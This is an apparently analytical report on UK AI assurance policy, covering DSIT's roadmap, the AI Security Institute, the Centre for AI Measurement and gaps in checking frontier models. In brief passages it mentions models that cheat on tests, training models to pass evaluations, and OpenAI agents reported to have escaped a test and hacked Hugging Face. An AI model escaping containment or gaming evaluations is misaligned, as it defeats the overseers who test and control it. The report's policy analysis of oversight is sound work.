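The table sorts the main passages, and two omissions, into the four categories used for all the documents.

| Document | Subject | Category |
|---|---|---|
| *Introduction* | Existential risk | Background |
| *Introduction* | GPT-4 as a model that assurance can cover | In scope |
| *Introduction* | Developers' tests for harmful capabilities | In scope |
| *Introduction* | New tools for identifying risks from advanced AI | Passed on, to the Institute |
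| November study | Catastrophic or existential risk | Absent |
| November study | Binding requirements for the most powerful systems | Passed on, to a future law and the Institute |
| November study | Joint research on new assurance techniques | In scope, shared with the Institute |
| November study | Systemic Safety grants | Passed on, to the Institute |
| November study | Outside scrutiny of public language models | In scope |
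| *AI Management Essentials* | Dangerous capabilities | Absent |
| *AI Management Essentials* | Reporting by the most advanced developers | Passed on, to the OECD |

Some of these decisions are debatable. One could read the box in the *Introduction* as leaving the whole subject to others, because DSIT expects developers to do the testing and the Institute to supply the tools. Developers' tests are in scope here because DSIT calls them assurance measures, and under its definition a developer can assure its own model, although such tests would not count as third-party assurance. The joint research is also borderline, because DSIT made it a task for the assurance programme but depended on another body's knowledge to carry it out.

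In the entries marked "in scope", DSIT repeatedly wrote as though assurance firms would have some part in checking frontier models, rather than reserving them for the Institute. But a firm that wanted to audit a language model for dangerous capabilities would find no criterion to apply, method to follow or customer to work for in these passages.

Existential risk is missing from the November study, but this matters less than it seems to, because DSIT had mentioned it in February only to set it aside. The November study was also about the market, and its examples of risk came from what businesses and the public had talked about. The omission of dangerous capabilities is harder to excuse. By November the Institute had been testing for them for a year, and DSIT was proposing to research new assurance techniques with it. Naming even one such capability would have given firms some idea of what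 the research was for.

### What became of the joint work and the spring update

DSIT promised a roadmap for third-party assurance and aimed to have it by the end of 2024, but the UK government didn't publish it until September 2025.

It is less clear what happened to the collaboration with the Institute. DSIT broke up RTA two months after announcing the plan, though the AI Opportunities Unit could have continued the work. DSIT had not said what the two teams would produce, so it would be difficult for outsiders to tell whether they had started or finished the work.

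The public update on growing the AI safety market should be easier to trace because it had a deadline. DSIT recorded no changes to the study's web page between its publication on 6 November 2024 and June 2026, more than a year after the update was due. But DSIT could have published the update elsewhere or included it in another announcement, so it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

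## What does the 2025 roadmap say about highly capable AI, and what has followed?

The innovation section of the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 contains the boldest forecast about AI in any of the five documents, and the only sum meant for assurance firms that want to check highly capable systems. In the rest of the roadmap, DSIT plans a profession of AI auditors but does not discuss whether they would audit frontier models. By December 2026 the government had set up a consortium to build the profession and a centre to improve AI measurement, but there was little sign that any assurance firm had received money for new tools.

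### Four barriers and four actions

The UK government named four barriers that hold back third-party assurance, and matched each with an action:

- Quality: customers can't easily tell a good service from a bad one. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues them. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Its action was to convene a consortium that would work towards an AI assurance profession.
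- Skills: firms struggle to find people who know enough about machine learning, law and governance. The consortium would help write a framework of the skills they need.
- Information access: companies under audit may withhold data or models to protect trade secrets, or because they don't know what the auditor needs. The consortium would map the information that each type of assurance requires, and guidelines would follow.
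- Innovation: AI is changing faster than the methods for checking it, and the UK has few places where developers and assurance firms can do research together. DSIT would set up an AI Assurance Innovation Fund.

The fund is the only measure in the 2025 roadmap aimed at highly capable AI. DSIT notes in the introduction that assurance firms find it hard to keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, but it treats AI systems as a single group when discussing quality, skills and information. The roadmap doesn't use the terms "general-purpose model", "foundation model" or "frontier model".

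The roadmap gives two different figures for the number of firms in the market. The minister, Feryal Clark, says in her foreword that there are more than 524, but the introduction gives 161 and attributes it to DSIT's November 2024 study, whose headline figure was 524. DSIT doesn't explain the difference, and no combination of the study's four types of supplier adds up to 161. The forecasts for 2035 differ because the study's £6.53 billion assumes that the market keeps growing at its recent rate, while the roadmap's £18.8 billion assumes that the UK overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. Neither forecast indicates how much anyone would pay for checks on a frontier model.

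### The forecast and the fund

DSIT wrote that AI performing at or above human level on most cognitive tasks "looks increasingly likely to emerge in the near future". It called this transformative AI and expected it to bring new risks as well as great opportunities. CDEI had left artificial general intelligence out of the 2021 roadmap, but four years later officials working on assurance were treating something very similar as a reason to act.

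DSIT does not describe the risks of highly capable AI in the 2025 roadmap. It doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophic risk, and it discusses cyber security mainly as a model for the AI assurance profession. An assurance firm would learn from the roadmap that the government expected a large change in what AI can do, but not which abilities to test for.

The fund was DSIT's response to the forecast. It would spend £11 million on new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable systems. These would be for organisations across the "value chain", from the companies that train models to those that build products on them and those that use the products. DSIT justified the spending by saying that investors had little incentive to pay for such tools, and that assurance firms knew too little about how developers built their models to prepare for the next ones.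 The sum is close to the £10 million of seed funding that the Social Market Foundation had proposed a year earlier.

The £11 million fund is also less than a twentieth of the £240 million that the AI Security Institute received in the 2025 Spending Review, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Institute has to employ researchers and run expensive tests, while a fund can start several projects with small grants. But £11 million is a modest response to a forecast of human-level AI, unless DSIT expected the Institute to do most of the work.

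The fund's purpose also became less clear on the day DSIT announced it. In the written statement to Parliament on DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), ministers said the fund would focus on the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, which include advanced manufacturing and digital technologies. The roadmap doesn't mention this focus. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon doesn't belong to any one sector, although an applicant could probably present it as a digital technology. DSIT was also considering using the fund for assurance pilots at its AI Adoption Hubs, alongside new AI products. Both the sector focus and the pilots favour tools for checking a particular product over tests of the underlying model.

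### What DSIT wrote about the Institute

To explain why existing research was not enough, DSIT described the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which had awarded just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias, and the work of the Institute. It wrote that the Institute's work focuses specifically on "security risks posed by advanced AI and evaluations conducted ...", and contrasted this with "assurance across the entire AI value chain".

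The part about security risks is clear and fits the Institute's change of name seven months earlier. The part about evaluations is puzzling because, taken literally, it means that the Institute's job is to study the tests that developers run on their own models. The Institute has described its work as a secondary check on those tests, but it mostly runs tests itself, and by January 2026 it had tested 30 frontier models.

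DSIT may have meant evaluations conducted with developers, or evaluations of developers' models. Either would be accurate and would explain the contrast with the value chain. The Institute would work at the start of the chain, where companies train models, and assurance firms would cover the rest. This is the most plausible reading, but it assumes that DSIT worded the sentence incorrectly.

Even the corrected sentence combines two distinctions, one between security and other risks, and one between developers and everyone further along the chain. In simple cases, either distinction gives the same division of work. The Institute tests whether a new model can plan a cyberattack, and the market checks whether a bank's chatbot quotes the right interest rate.

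In other cases they conflict. A model might give less ambitious career advice to poorer teenagers, whichever product they use, which is a problem that originates with the developer but isn't a security risk. If a company gives fraudsters a way in by connecting a well-tested model to its payment system, the security risk comes from the company's setup rather than from the developer. DSIT's wording doesn't settle who should look for either problem.

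DSIT was describing the Institute in this passage to explain why a new fund was necessary. It was not formally assigning responsibilities, and it didn't tell assurance firms to avoid security risks or frontier models. The fund was for highly capable AI, and the value chain includes the companies that train it. So the roadmap gives the market and the Institute overlapping subjects and leaves them to decide how to divide the work.

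Ministers have continued to present the two as separate efforts. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the House of Commons in May 2026 that, to ensure responsible development, the government was building expertise within government through the Institute, developing a wider assurance sector, and regulating AI at the point of use.

### Would auditors with certificates help?

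DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to begin with people, and suggested certifying auditors first because auditing is relatively mature and important for independent checks.

The Alan Turing Institute studied the skills of AI auditors for DSIT. It found that auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and that those who do technical assessments need deep knowledge of complex systems. These skills would be useful for assessing frontier models too, but tests for dangerous capabilities may also need microbiologists or professional hackers, who are unlikely to train as AI auditors.

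This obstacle need not be permanent. DSIT cites the UK Cyber Security Council as a successful scheme, which set a standard of competence for the whole profession and also recognises specialisms within it. An AI assurance profession could add a specialism in testing frontier models. But examiners would have trouble deciding what a specialist should know, because testing methods are still changing.

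The voluntary code of ethics that DSIT wanted could be useful sooner. Suppose an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement discovers that a client's model can help someone attack a power station. A code could state whether the auditor should tell the government, even if the client objects. It couldn't override the agreement, so auditors would have to write the exception into their contracts in advance. DSIT doesn't discuss cases like this, but a rule about them would take little effort to write and would matter more for frontier models than for most systems auditors see.

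DSIT thought it was too early to certify assurance processes because certification can be slow, a certified process is hard to update as practice improves, and a certificate might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. Common Criteria certification of cyber security products, for example, takes six months to a year on average. These reasons apply especially well to frontier models, since both the models and the best ways to test them could change before a certificate was issued.

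Accreditation is further along. UKAS has been working to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In September 2025, seven of these bodies were close to accreditation and 12 more had applications in progress. A frontier developer could obtain this certification, which would give its customers some evidence of how the company manages AI but not of what its models can do.

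None of the three options certifies AI products, and DSIT put product certification outside the roadmap's scope. It wrote only that its approach would complement such certification "should a regime emerge". This is a large omission for a bank choosing between two models. The bank might learn that its auditor was qualified, but it could not look for a certificate on either model, and the AI Security Institute doesn't declare models safe either. Still, DSIT had good reason to be cautious, since a certificate for a frontier model could give false reassurance without agreed criteria.

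### Who has the information?

The 2024 study concluded that independent firms need access to models and cooperation from developers. In the roadmap, DSIT listed five kinds of information these firms need: the requirements that define what the system is for, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing it, and documents about how the organisation manages it. Access could range from "white box", which includes the system's inner workings, to documents only. DSIT left the consortium to work out which level each service needs.

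The list works well when one company controls the whole system. An employer that has trained its own recruitment tool can give an auditor all five items. A bank that has built a chatbot on a closed general-purpose model can explain what the chatbot is for, supply records of its conversations, and describe how staff monitor it. But the bank doesn't have the model's parameters or training data, and may get little warning when the developer changes the model.

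DSIT asked the consortium to find out what information assurance providers require "from their customers". In this example the customer is the bank, so the consortium could overlook the developer, which holds most of the information the auditor lacks. techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for an event that September, describes the same task as mapping the information that developers need to give assurance providers. If the consortium is following that description, its scope includes developers of general-purpose models, though it has no power to make them supply anything. DSIT promised only to explore "levers" for putting the eventual guidelines into practice.

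Access matters a good deal when auditors check a model for dangerous capabilities, because an auditor with only documents would learn what the developer had tested and found but could not look for anything the developer had missed. DSIT did not repeat the government's 2023 advice that outside evaluators should be able to train a frontier model further and examine it without its safeguards, although white-box access could include both.

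### The secure enclave pilot

DSIT suggests secure enclaves for AI evaluation as one remedy for the access problem. The AI Security Institute had piloted them with the American frontier developer Anthropic and OpenMined (the privacy technology organisation mentioned in the 2024 study). DSIT covers the pilot in one sentence and does not describe the model, the test or the result.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware. It encrypts or otherwise shields the data inside, so even the person who runs the machine can't normally read it. It can also produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running, which outsiders can check before they send it anything.

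This is useful when the developer and the tester both have secrets. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model. The tester may not want to reveal the questions, because some could be dangerous in themselves and a developer could train a model to do well on them. To use an enclave, the two sides would first agree on a program that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. Each would check that the enclave was running that program, then send in its own encrypted material. The program would release only the agreed results, such as a score.

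For assurance firms, this could remove one of the main reasons developers give for refusing access. But a score may not be enough, since models sometimes cheat and the tester may need to read a record of what they did. The developer and the tester could agree to release those records too, but they might reveal some of the questions or something about how the model works. The tester would also need proof that the model in the enclave was the one the developer was selling.

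An enclave also can't help if someone with influence over the developer opposes the test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* how the White House asked frontier developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The Institute regained access after 17 days. An assurance firm would have been much less likely to change a government's mind.

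The pilot shows that at least one frontier developer was willing to try this kind of arrangement with a government institute. DSIT did not announce plans to offer such an arrangement to private firms.

### Sorting the passages

The table sorts the roadmap's main passages on highly capable AI, and some related ones, into the categories used for the earlier documents.

| Subject | Category |
|---|---|
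| Human-level AI in the near future | Background |
| New tools for the risks of highly capable AI | In scope, through the Innovation Fund |
| Security risks from advanced AI | Passed on, to the Institute |
| Auditors' access to models | In scope, for AI systems in general |
| Certification of AI products | Excluded |
| Dangerous capabilities | Absent |
| Catastrophic risk | Absent |

Product certification needs its own label because DSIT mentions it, declines to deal with it and doesn't assign it to anyone else. The entry on security risks is debatable because DSIT described the Institute's focus without reserving those risks for the Institute, and a tool paid for by the fund could also address them.

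### The consortium

The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. DSIT convened it, and BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT, leads it. The consortium aims to support a recognised AI assurance profession, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists members including UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. An advisory group led by techUK represents companies that build, buy and use AI.

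The consortium has the three tasks DSIT set out in the roadmap: the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes these as the tasks for the consortium's first year, which runs to the middle of 2027. A professional certificate would come later, probably starting with auditors. In September 2026 techUK reported that all three were under way.

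Frontier models are neither explicitly included nor ruled out. techUK's June statement covered defence, financial services, health, justice and education, and pointed out that most organisations buy AI rather than build it. A consortium that takes its priorities from these sectors will probably write its framework for people who check products.

The code of ethics could directly affect frontier developers, who do much of the testing of their own models. The consortium's agenda covers assurance teams inside organisations as well as independent firms, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*, so the code could apply to the developers' own testers. They might find it easier to object to a rushed test if they could point to a professional duty. But the code is voluntary, and a developer under pressure to release a model could hire people who hadn't signed it.

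### Did the fund open?

DSIT promised in the roadmap that the first round of the fund would open for applications in spring 2026, and the government repeated this in January. The government probably missed that date. In its notice for the event on 28 September, techUK planned a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that applications had not opened months earlier.

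The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, listed the fund as active in July. The entry is weak evidence that money was available, because it gives the starting year as 2023, two years before DSIT announced the fund. It describes the fund's aims, including "scalable and adaptive solutions" for highly capable AI, but lists no awards. As of December 2026, it was unclear whether the government had published criteria for applicants or awarded any grants.

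It is also unclear how much of the £11 million fund is left. In January 2026 DSIT signed a £10.5 million contract (£12.6 million with VAT) for a new Centre for AI Measurement. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reported that the Centre forms part of the fund. If all of the £10.5 million came from the fund, only £500,000 would remain, about as much as the Fairness Innovation Challenge awarded to its four teams. The price with VAT is more than the whole fund, so DSIT may have found some of the money elsewhere.

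The Centre may have become the main way of spending the fund. NPL, which runs the Centre, calls it a "cornerstone" of the fund and says it will deliver on the fund's objectives. Spending the money this way could be reasonable, since better measurement methods might help every firm in the market. But firms reading the roadmap could have expected a chance to apply for a share of £11 million instead.

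### The Centre for AI Measurement

NPL is the UK's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. DSIT gave it the Centre's contract without a competition, on the grounds that there was no reasonable alternative for technical reasons. According to DSIT's official notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract runs for four years from 1 April 2026. It covers new testing tools, evaluation research, support for companies that develop assurance products, and knowledge sharing.

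The research is to have "a focus on highly capable AI systems", so frontier models are nominally in scope. This is a firmer commitment than anything in the consortium's tasks. But the targets in the notice are only numerical, such as at least three research outputs a year, which NPL could meet with papers on facial recognition alone.

Metrology could address a weakness in tests of frontier models. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that anyone relying on a test result needs to know the conditions of the test, how uncertain the result is and how far it applies in their own setting. AISI found that a model can score higher on the same task when the tester lets it use more computing power. If testers followed a common protocol for such choices and reported how much the scores varied, one laboratory could interpret another's results. An assurance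 firm could then offer a repeatable test and explain its limits to a client. Somebody would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable, and NPL has no authority to do that.

The Centre has barely started. In September it asked assurance providers, developers, regulators and others which problems in AI testing need attention, and it will use their answers to help set its first priorities. Replies were due by 9 October, six months into the contract, and the Centre officially launched on 10 November. According to the programme, NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the day was to include talks on measurement protocols, panels on the science of measurement and on the assurance industry, and details of "future funding and support opportunities". None of the listed speakers worked for a frontier developer, although the Institute's deputy director for strategy, Oliver Jones,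 was on the measurement panel.

The Institute's role in the Centre remains unclear. Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) reported in January that the Centre would bring the Institute together with regulators, companies and other parts of government. In June techUK went further, writing that NPL and the Institute "anchor" the work on innovation and measurement. But NPL is the only supplier in the contract. The joint research on assurance techniques that DSIT promised in November 2024 may have become the Centre, which at least brings the two programmes together. It is not yet known whether the Institute will share its methods there or only its advice.

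### A year after the roadmap

techUK invited people from the industry to an afternoon event in London in September, organised around the roadmap's four subjects. They were to compare the draft skills framework with their own experience, discuss where access to information was still a problem, and consider how the market could prepare for "step-changes in AI capability". Highly capable AI was again a topic under innovation. The notice gives only the plan for the day, so it can't show whether participants thought the roadmap was working.

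The assurance programme probably moved to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade after the government broke up DSIT in July. The evidence is that Catherine Page, who was due to give the government's speech at NPL's November launch, leads on AI adoption there. The Institute is in the Cabinet Office, but Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reports that one minister, Narayan, works across both departments.

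Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the Institute to do much more for assurance firms. They want the government to help make Inspect, the Institute's free testing software, a standard tool across the industry. They also want the Institute to help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, so that UKAS could certify those that meet them. This would give firms the criteria and some of the customers they lack for work on powerful models. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this would take the Institute beyond "its current remit as a security research body", and that ministers would have to widen its mandate.

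## Which tasks have been given to neither the assurance market nor the Institute?

The UK government has not asked anyone to check whether a frontier developer keeps to its own safety policy, and nobody has overall responsibility for models that only a developer's staff use. Three other tasks are only partly assigned: finding bias in a model rather than in one product, tracking what happens when millions of people use the same model, and telling the public what testers found. The good reasons for leaving weapons tests to the AI Security Institute and product checks to assurance firms don't explain these gaps.

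### One model, six questions

Suppose a company releases a new frontier model in the UK. Businesses build products on it, and the public can use it through a chatbot. The table shows who has taken on each of six questions about the model.

| Question | Assurance market | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Can it help someone build a weapon? | No task | Tests for this if the developer agrees |
| Does it discriminate when employers use it in hiring? | Checks individual hiring products | No longer a priority |
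| Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | No task | No task |
| Is it safe while only the company's staff use it? | No task | Examines some developers' monitoring, by agreement |
| What harm comes from millions of people using it at once? | No task | Researches some effects, such as persuasion |
| Who tells the public the result? | The client decides | Publishes a selection |

The Institute is clearly responsible for the question about weapons. But it needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release, and none of the assurance documents names anyone who would step in if the developer refused. The public would then have only the developer's own tests to rely on.

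Hiring is less well covered than it looks. Recruitment tools are the standard example in UK assurance guidance, and the Equality Act 2010 sets out what an auditor should look for, but a check on one employer's product can miss a bias in the model. Suppose the model shortlists 40% of men and 30% of equally qualified women. An employer with 20 applicants of each sex would expect to shortlist eight men and six women, a difference that could easily be chance. A tester with 5,000 invented CVs for each sex would expect the model to shortlist 2,000 men and 1,500 women, a difference very unlikely to be chance. An auditor could run the larger test on the employer's product, but a firm that hires three people a year is unlikely to pay for it, and every other firm using the model would have to buy much the same test.

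All these employers could learn of a risk from one test of the model itself. DSIT originally gave this subject to the Institute. Ministers later pointed to the assurance programme instead, but did not ask assurance firms to test the underlying models. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems. Those firms are often less able than developers to spot a risk or prevent the harm.

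No one has been given the task of checking whether developers follow their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, or to develop further, without better protection. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. In 2023 the UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish such policies to improve transparency. Anyone can now read them, but an outsider would also need a company's test results, the dates of its decisions and the reasons for any exceptions to check whether it had kept its promises.

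The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), a study of foundation model evaluation, draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. Some asked how outsiders could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold in its developer's framework. Some doubted that a company would ever halt a project because of its framework, and expected a delayed release at most.

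A certifier working to the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard might read some of the same records, but the government hasn't asked certifiers to compare them with the framework. The 2025 roadmap covers independent firms rather than companies' internal teams, as techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* points out. It therefore sets no expectations for the developer's own testers.

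Internal use is a problem for assurance because a model used only by its developer has no customer to commission an audit. The Institute may test the model before release, but by then the company's staff may have been using it for some time. Harm can also occur before release, as when OpenAI agents escaped from one of the company's tests and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among the ten gaps it identifies.

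Outsiders learn about internal use partly from staff who leave. In October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs why they had quit over safety, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Relying on their accounts is a poor substitute for inspection, especially as the committee also found that whistleblowers lack sufficient protection. Inspection would be difficult, though, because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China.

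Testing before release can't establish what will happen when millions of people use a model. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice once in 100,000 conversations. A tester who has 10,000 conversations with it has about a 90% chance of never seeing that advice, but if the public has ten million conversations a day, about 100 of them will include it. Other harms don't appear in any single conversation or product. If most employers in a trade use the same model to screen applications, someone it scores too low may get no interviews anywhere, even if every employer's bias audit finds nothing wrong.

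In 2023 DSIT suggested that the Institute could collate and share data on how people use AI, and could draw on incident reports after a model's release. The Institute has since studied persuasion and flattery, but it can't require developers to supply usage data or report incidents. Laboratory tests can't replace this information, because testers can't recreate an economy or a culture. The Ada Lovelace Institute called AI's effects on economies and cultures difficult or impossible to evaluate.

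Nobody has to publish the results for a particular model. The government's definition of assurance includes communication, but an auditor usually reports to a client, who can keep the report private. The Institute publishes findings on only the models it chooses. Its Frontier AI Trends Report combines results from more than 30 models to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Readers can use it to see how quickly models are improving at cyber tasks, but not to judge the risk of a particular model, such as the one behind a bank's new chatbot.

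### Is the division defensible?

One argument for the division is that assurance policy is meant for firms adopting AI. A shop that wants a chatbot to handle refunds has little use for a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The shop couldn't judge the result or change the model, and if it had to pay for the test, it might decide not to use AI at all.

This is a good reason not to make the shop pay for the work, but it doesn't justify leaving the work undone, because the shop still depends on a developer whose promises nobody has checked. The UK government also created its Innovation Fund for the risks of highly capable AI, so it evidently doesn't think assurance should stop at ordinary products.

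Defenders can also argue that risk depends on use. One expert interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AI testers to follow evaluators in aviation, nuclear energy and healthcare, who look for problems that could arise where people will use the technology. The researchers agreed that nobody can test a model's safety "in a vacuum", because safety depends on the model's users, its interface and the tools connected to it.

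But the same researchers warned that one model's failures could spread to hundreds of applications, and saw value in testing the model in a laboratory as well as checking each use. Ministers accepted a version of this argument when they founded the Institute to test models directly. Because the Institute tests models for weapons risks, ministers can't easily cite the importance of context to explain why nobody tests the same models for bias.

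The argument from secrecy is stronger, at least for weapons tests. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that state institutes have an important role because they have access to national security information. A private firm could hire scientists with security clearance, but it would still need the government to share the information.

But secrecy doesn't justify the gap on safety frameworks. Accountants routinely read confidential records under contract. An AI auditor could read a developer's records on the same terms, and the Institute could confirm the few results too sensitive for the auditor to see. Secrecy also doesn't explain why nobody collects figures on how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

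Critics of the division object that developers can refuse testing because the Institute has no power to require it. Governments can also interfere, as when the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the Institute. Under the Institute's current terms, companies can largely decide for themselves whether their models are powerful enough to need independent safety testing. In the same month, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four companies to give evidence and proposed asking whether companies should make that decision (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

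Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that the Institute has tested more than 30 models this way. Companies may cooperate more openly with it because it can't punish them. The Tony Blair Institute argued that making the AI Security Institute a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that it had to act carefully as calls for regulation grew. Compulsory tests could also be less informative. The Ada Lovelace researchers warned that companies required to pass certain evaluations would have an incentive to train their models to pass them.

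Parliament could address the worry about trust by giving another body the power to demand access and leaving the Institute to do the testing. In October 2026, ministers were seeking a power of this kind in a cyber security bill. Such a power would not stop developers from training their models for the test, though testers could reduce that problem by keeping some questions secret. It might also lead some companies to delay releasing their models in Britain.

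Nobody certifies the result either, so even a developer that cooperates fully can't show its customers an official verdict. Defenders of the Institute reply that an honest verdict would be impossible. Of the 16 experts in the Ada Lovelace study, 13 agreed that evaluations can show a model is unsafe but can't prove it is safe.

However, a certificate could make narrower claims than that a model is safe, such as which version the testers examined, for how long, with or without its safeguards, and whether the developer acted on their findings. Similarly, a company's auditor gives an opinion on its accounts without promising that the company will survive. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that UK public companies must have their accounts audited every year by registered firms, under the supervision of the Financial Reporting Council. Model evaluations have no equivalent system, partly because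 of legal choices rather than scientific limits.

The last objection is that buyers may misread what assurance covers. For example, a seller of recruitment software might advertise that a certified AI auditor has checked the product. A personnel manager might then assume that someone has also tested the underlying model for security and dangerous abilities, when the auditor only compared shortlisting rates. There is little evidence on how often buyers make this mistake, but members of the public in the government's focus groups found certificates reassuring for most of the products they discussed, so the possibility deserves attention.

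The UK government left product certification out of its roadmap, so there is no official "assured" label for buyers to misread. But sellers can still advertise the auditor's qualifications, and a buyer may not see the difference between a qualified auditor and a certified product. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than people. One low-cost remedy would be to require every assurance report to list what the auditor did not examine. The consortium drafting the professional code of ethics could add this rule without waiting for a new law.

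On balance, it makes sense for the Institute to test models for biological weapons risks and for assurance firms to check a particular employer's software, since each is better placed than the other to do its task. The gaps between these two tasks are much harder to defend, because neither secrecy nor customers' needs can explain them.

### What outsiders have proposed

The pseudonymous commentator wildandempty observed in *Auditing AI Without Illusions* that the 2025 roadmap shapes a market without discussing product regulation. Most outside proposals would add legal duties, and some would also fund new technology.

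The July 2024 briefing from the Social Market Foundation and the UK Day One Project, which develops policies for the government, combined money for start-ups and prizes with a plan for mandatory standards. The standards would apply only where risks were significant, such as in critical national infrastructure. They could cover much of the government's 2023 guide for frontier developers, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, model evaluations, reporting and protection against theft.

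If the government had done this, the rules in a developer's safety framework could have become legal requirements, and an auditor would have had something definite to check. The paper also predicted that the standards would create customers, as emissions rules did for clean technology. It contrasted its plan with DSIT's portfolio, which collects existing techniques, whereas the plan would fund technologies that were undeveloped or didn't yet exist. One suggestion was a £10 million prize for ways to prove facts about a model, such as whether it has certain safeguards, without revealing private information.

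The prizes would help with access, but a technique that lets outsiders verify a model's safeguards is of little use if nobody is responsible for checking them. The mandatory standards were therefore the more important part of the plan.

The Ada Lovelace researchers were more cautious about testing. They ranked three ways governments could use evaluations, from most to least workable: exploring what risks exist, investigating a particular model or company, and deciding whether a model may go on sale. They wanted regulators to have new powers, including the option to block models that appear unsafe, and wanted governments to support outside evaluators through certification schemes and guaranteed access. They also thought the people a model affects should help decide what testers look for.

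The interviews date from early 2024, and testing methods have improved since then, but the findings on access and incentives are less dated. Interviewees said that an evaluator's access often depended on its relationship with the developer, which could compromise its independence. One worried that companies might pick the evaluators they expected to be most lenient, and another that companies might control what evaluators publish. A larger assurance market would not solve either problem while developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

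Parliamentary committees have gone further towards regulation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. Its 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for both developers and the firms that deploy their systems (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*). The committee also wanted a new oversight body for the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Such a body could require a developer to check its model for hiring bias before employers buy products built on it.

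The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed more of the six questions. Besides controls on internal use, it wanted independent verification of developers' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and mandatory incident reporting. One of its five suggested approaches is a broad legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which a court or regulator would struggle to apply without knowing how much risk is acceptable. The committee recognised this, and put the lack of defined harms and thresholds first on its list of gaps.

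Two other proposals would keep the Institute out of regulation but have it work more closely with assurance firms. The Tony Blair Institute wanted it to support outside assessments of frontier systems and of whether developers' safety practices are adequate. This is close to the missing check on whether companies follow their safety frameworks. It also goes further, because a company can fully follow a weak framework and still have inadequate safety practices.

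Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the Institute to help set requirements for firms that check critical infrastructure, but they also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Training an industry would take up some of the same people's time. To avoid weakening the Institute's existing tests, ministers would have to fund the training on top of its testing budget.

### How the EU handles outside evaluation

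The European Union now normally expects independent evaluation of the most powerful models. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, document serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. The Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

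The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. An appendix requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model, as well as testing it themselves.

The online summary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out two exceptions. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

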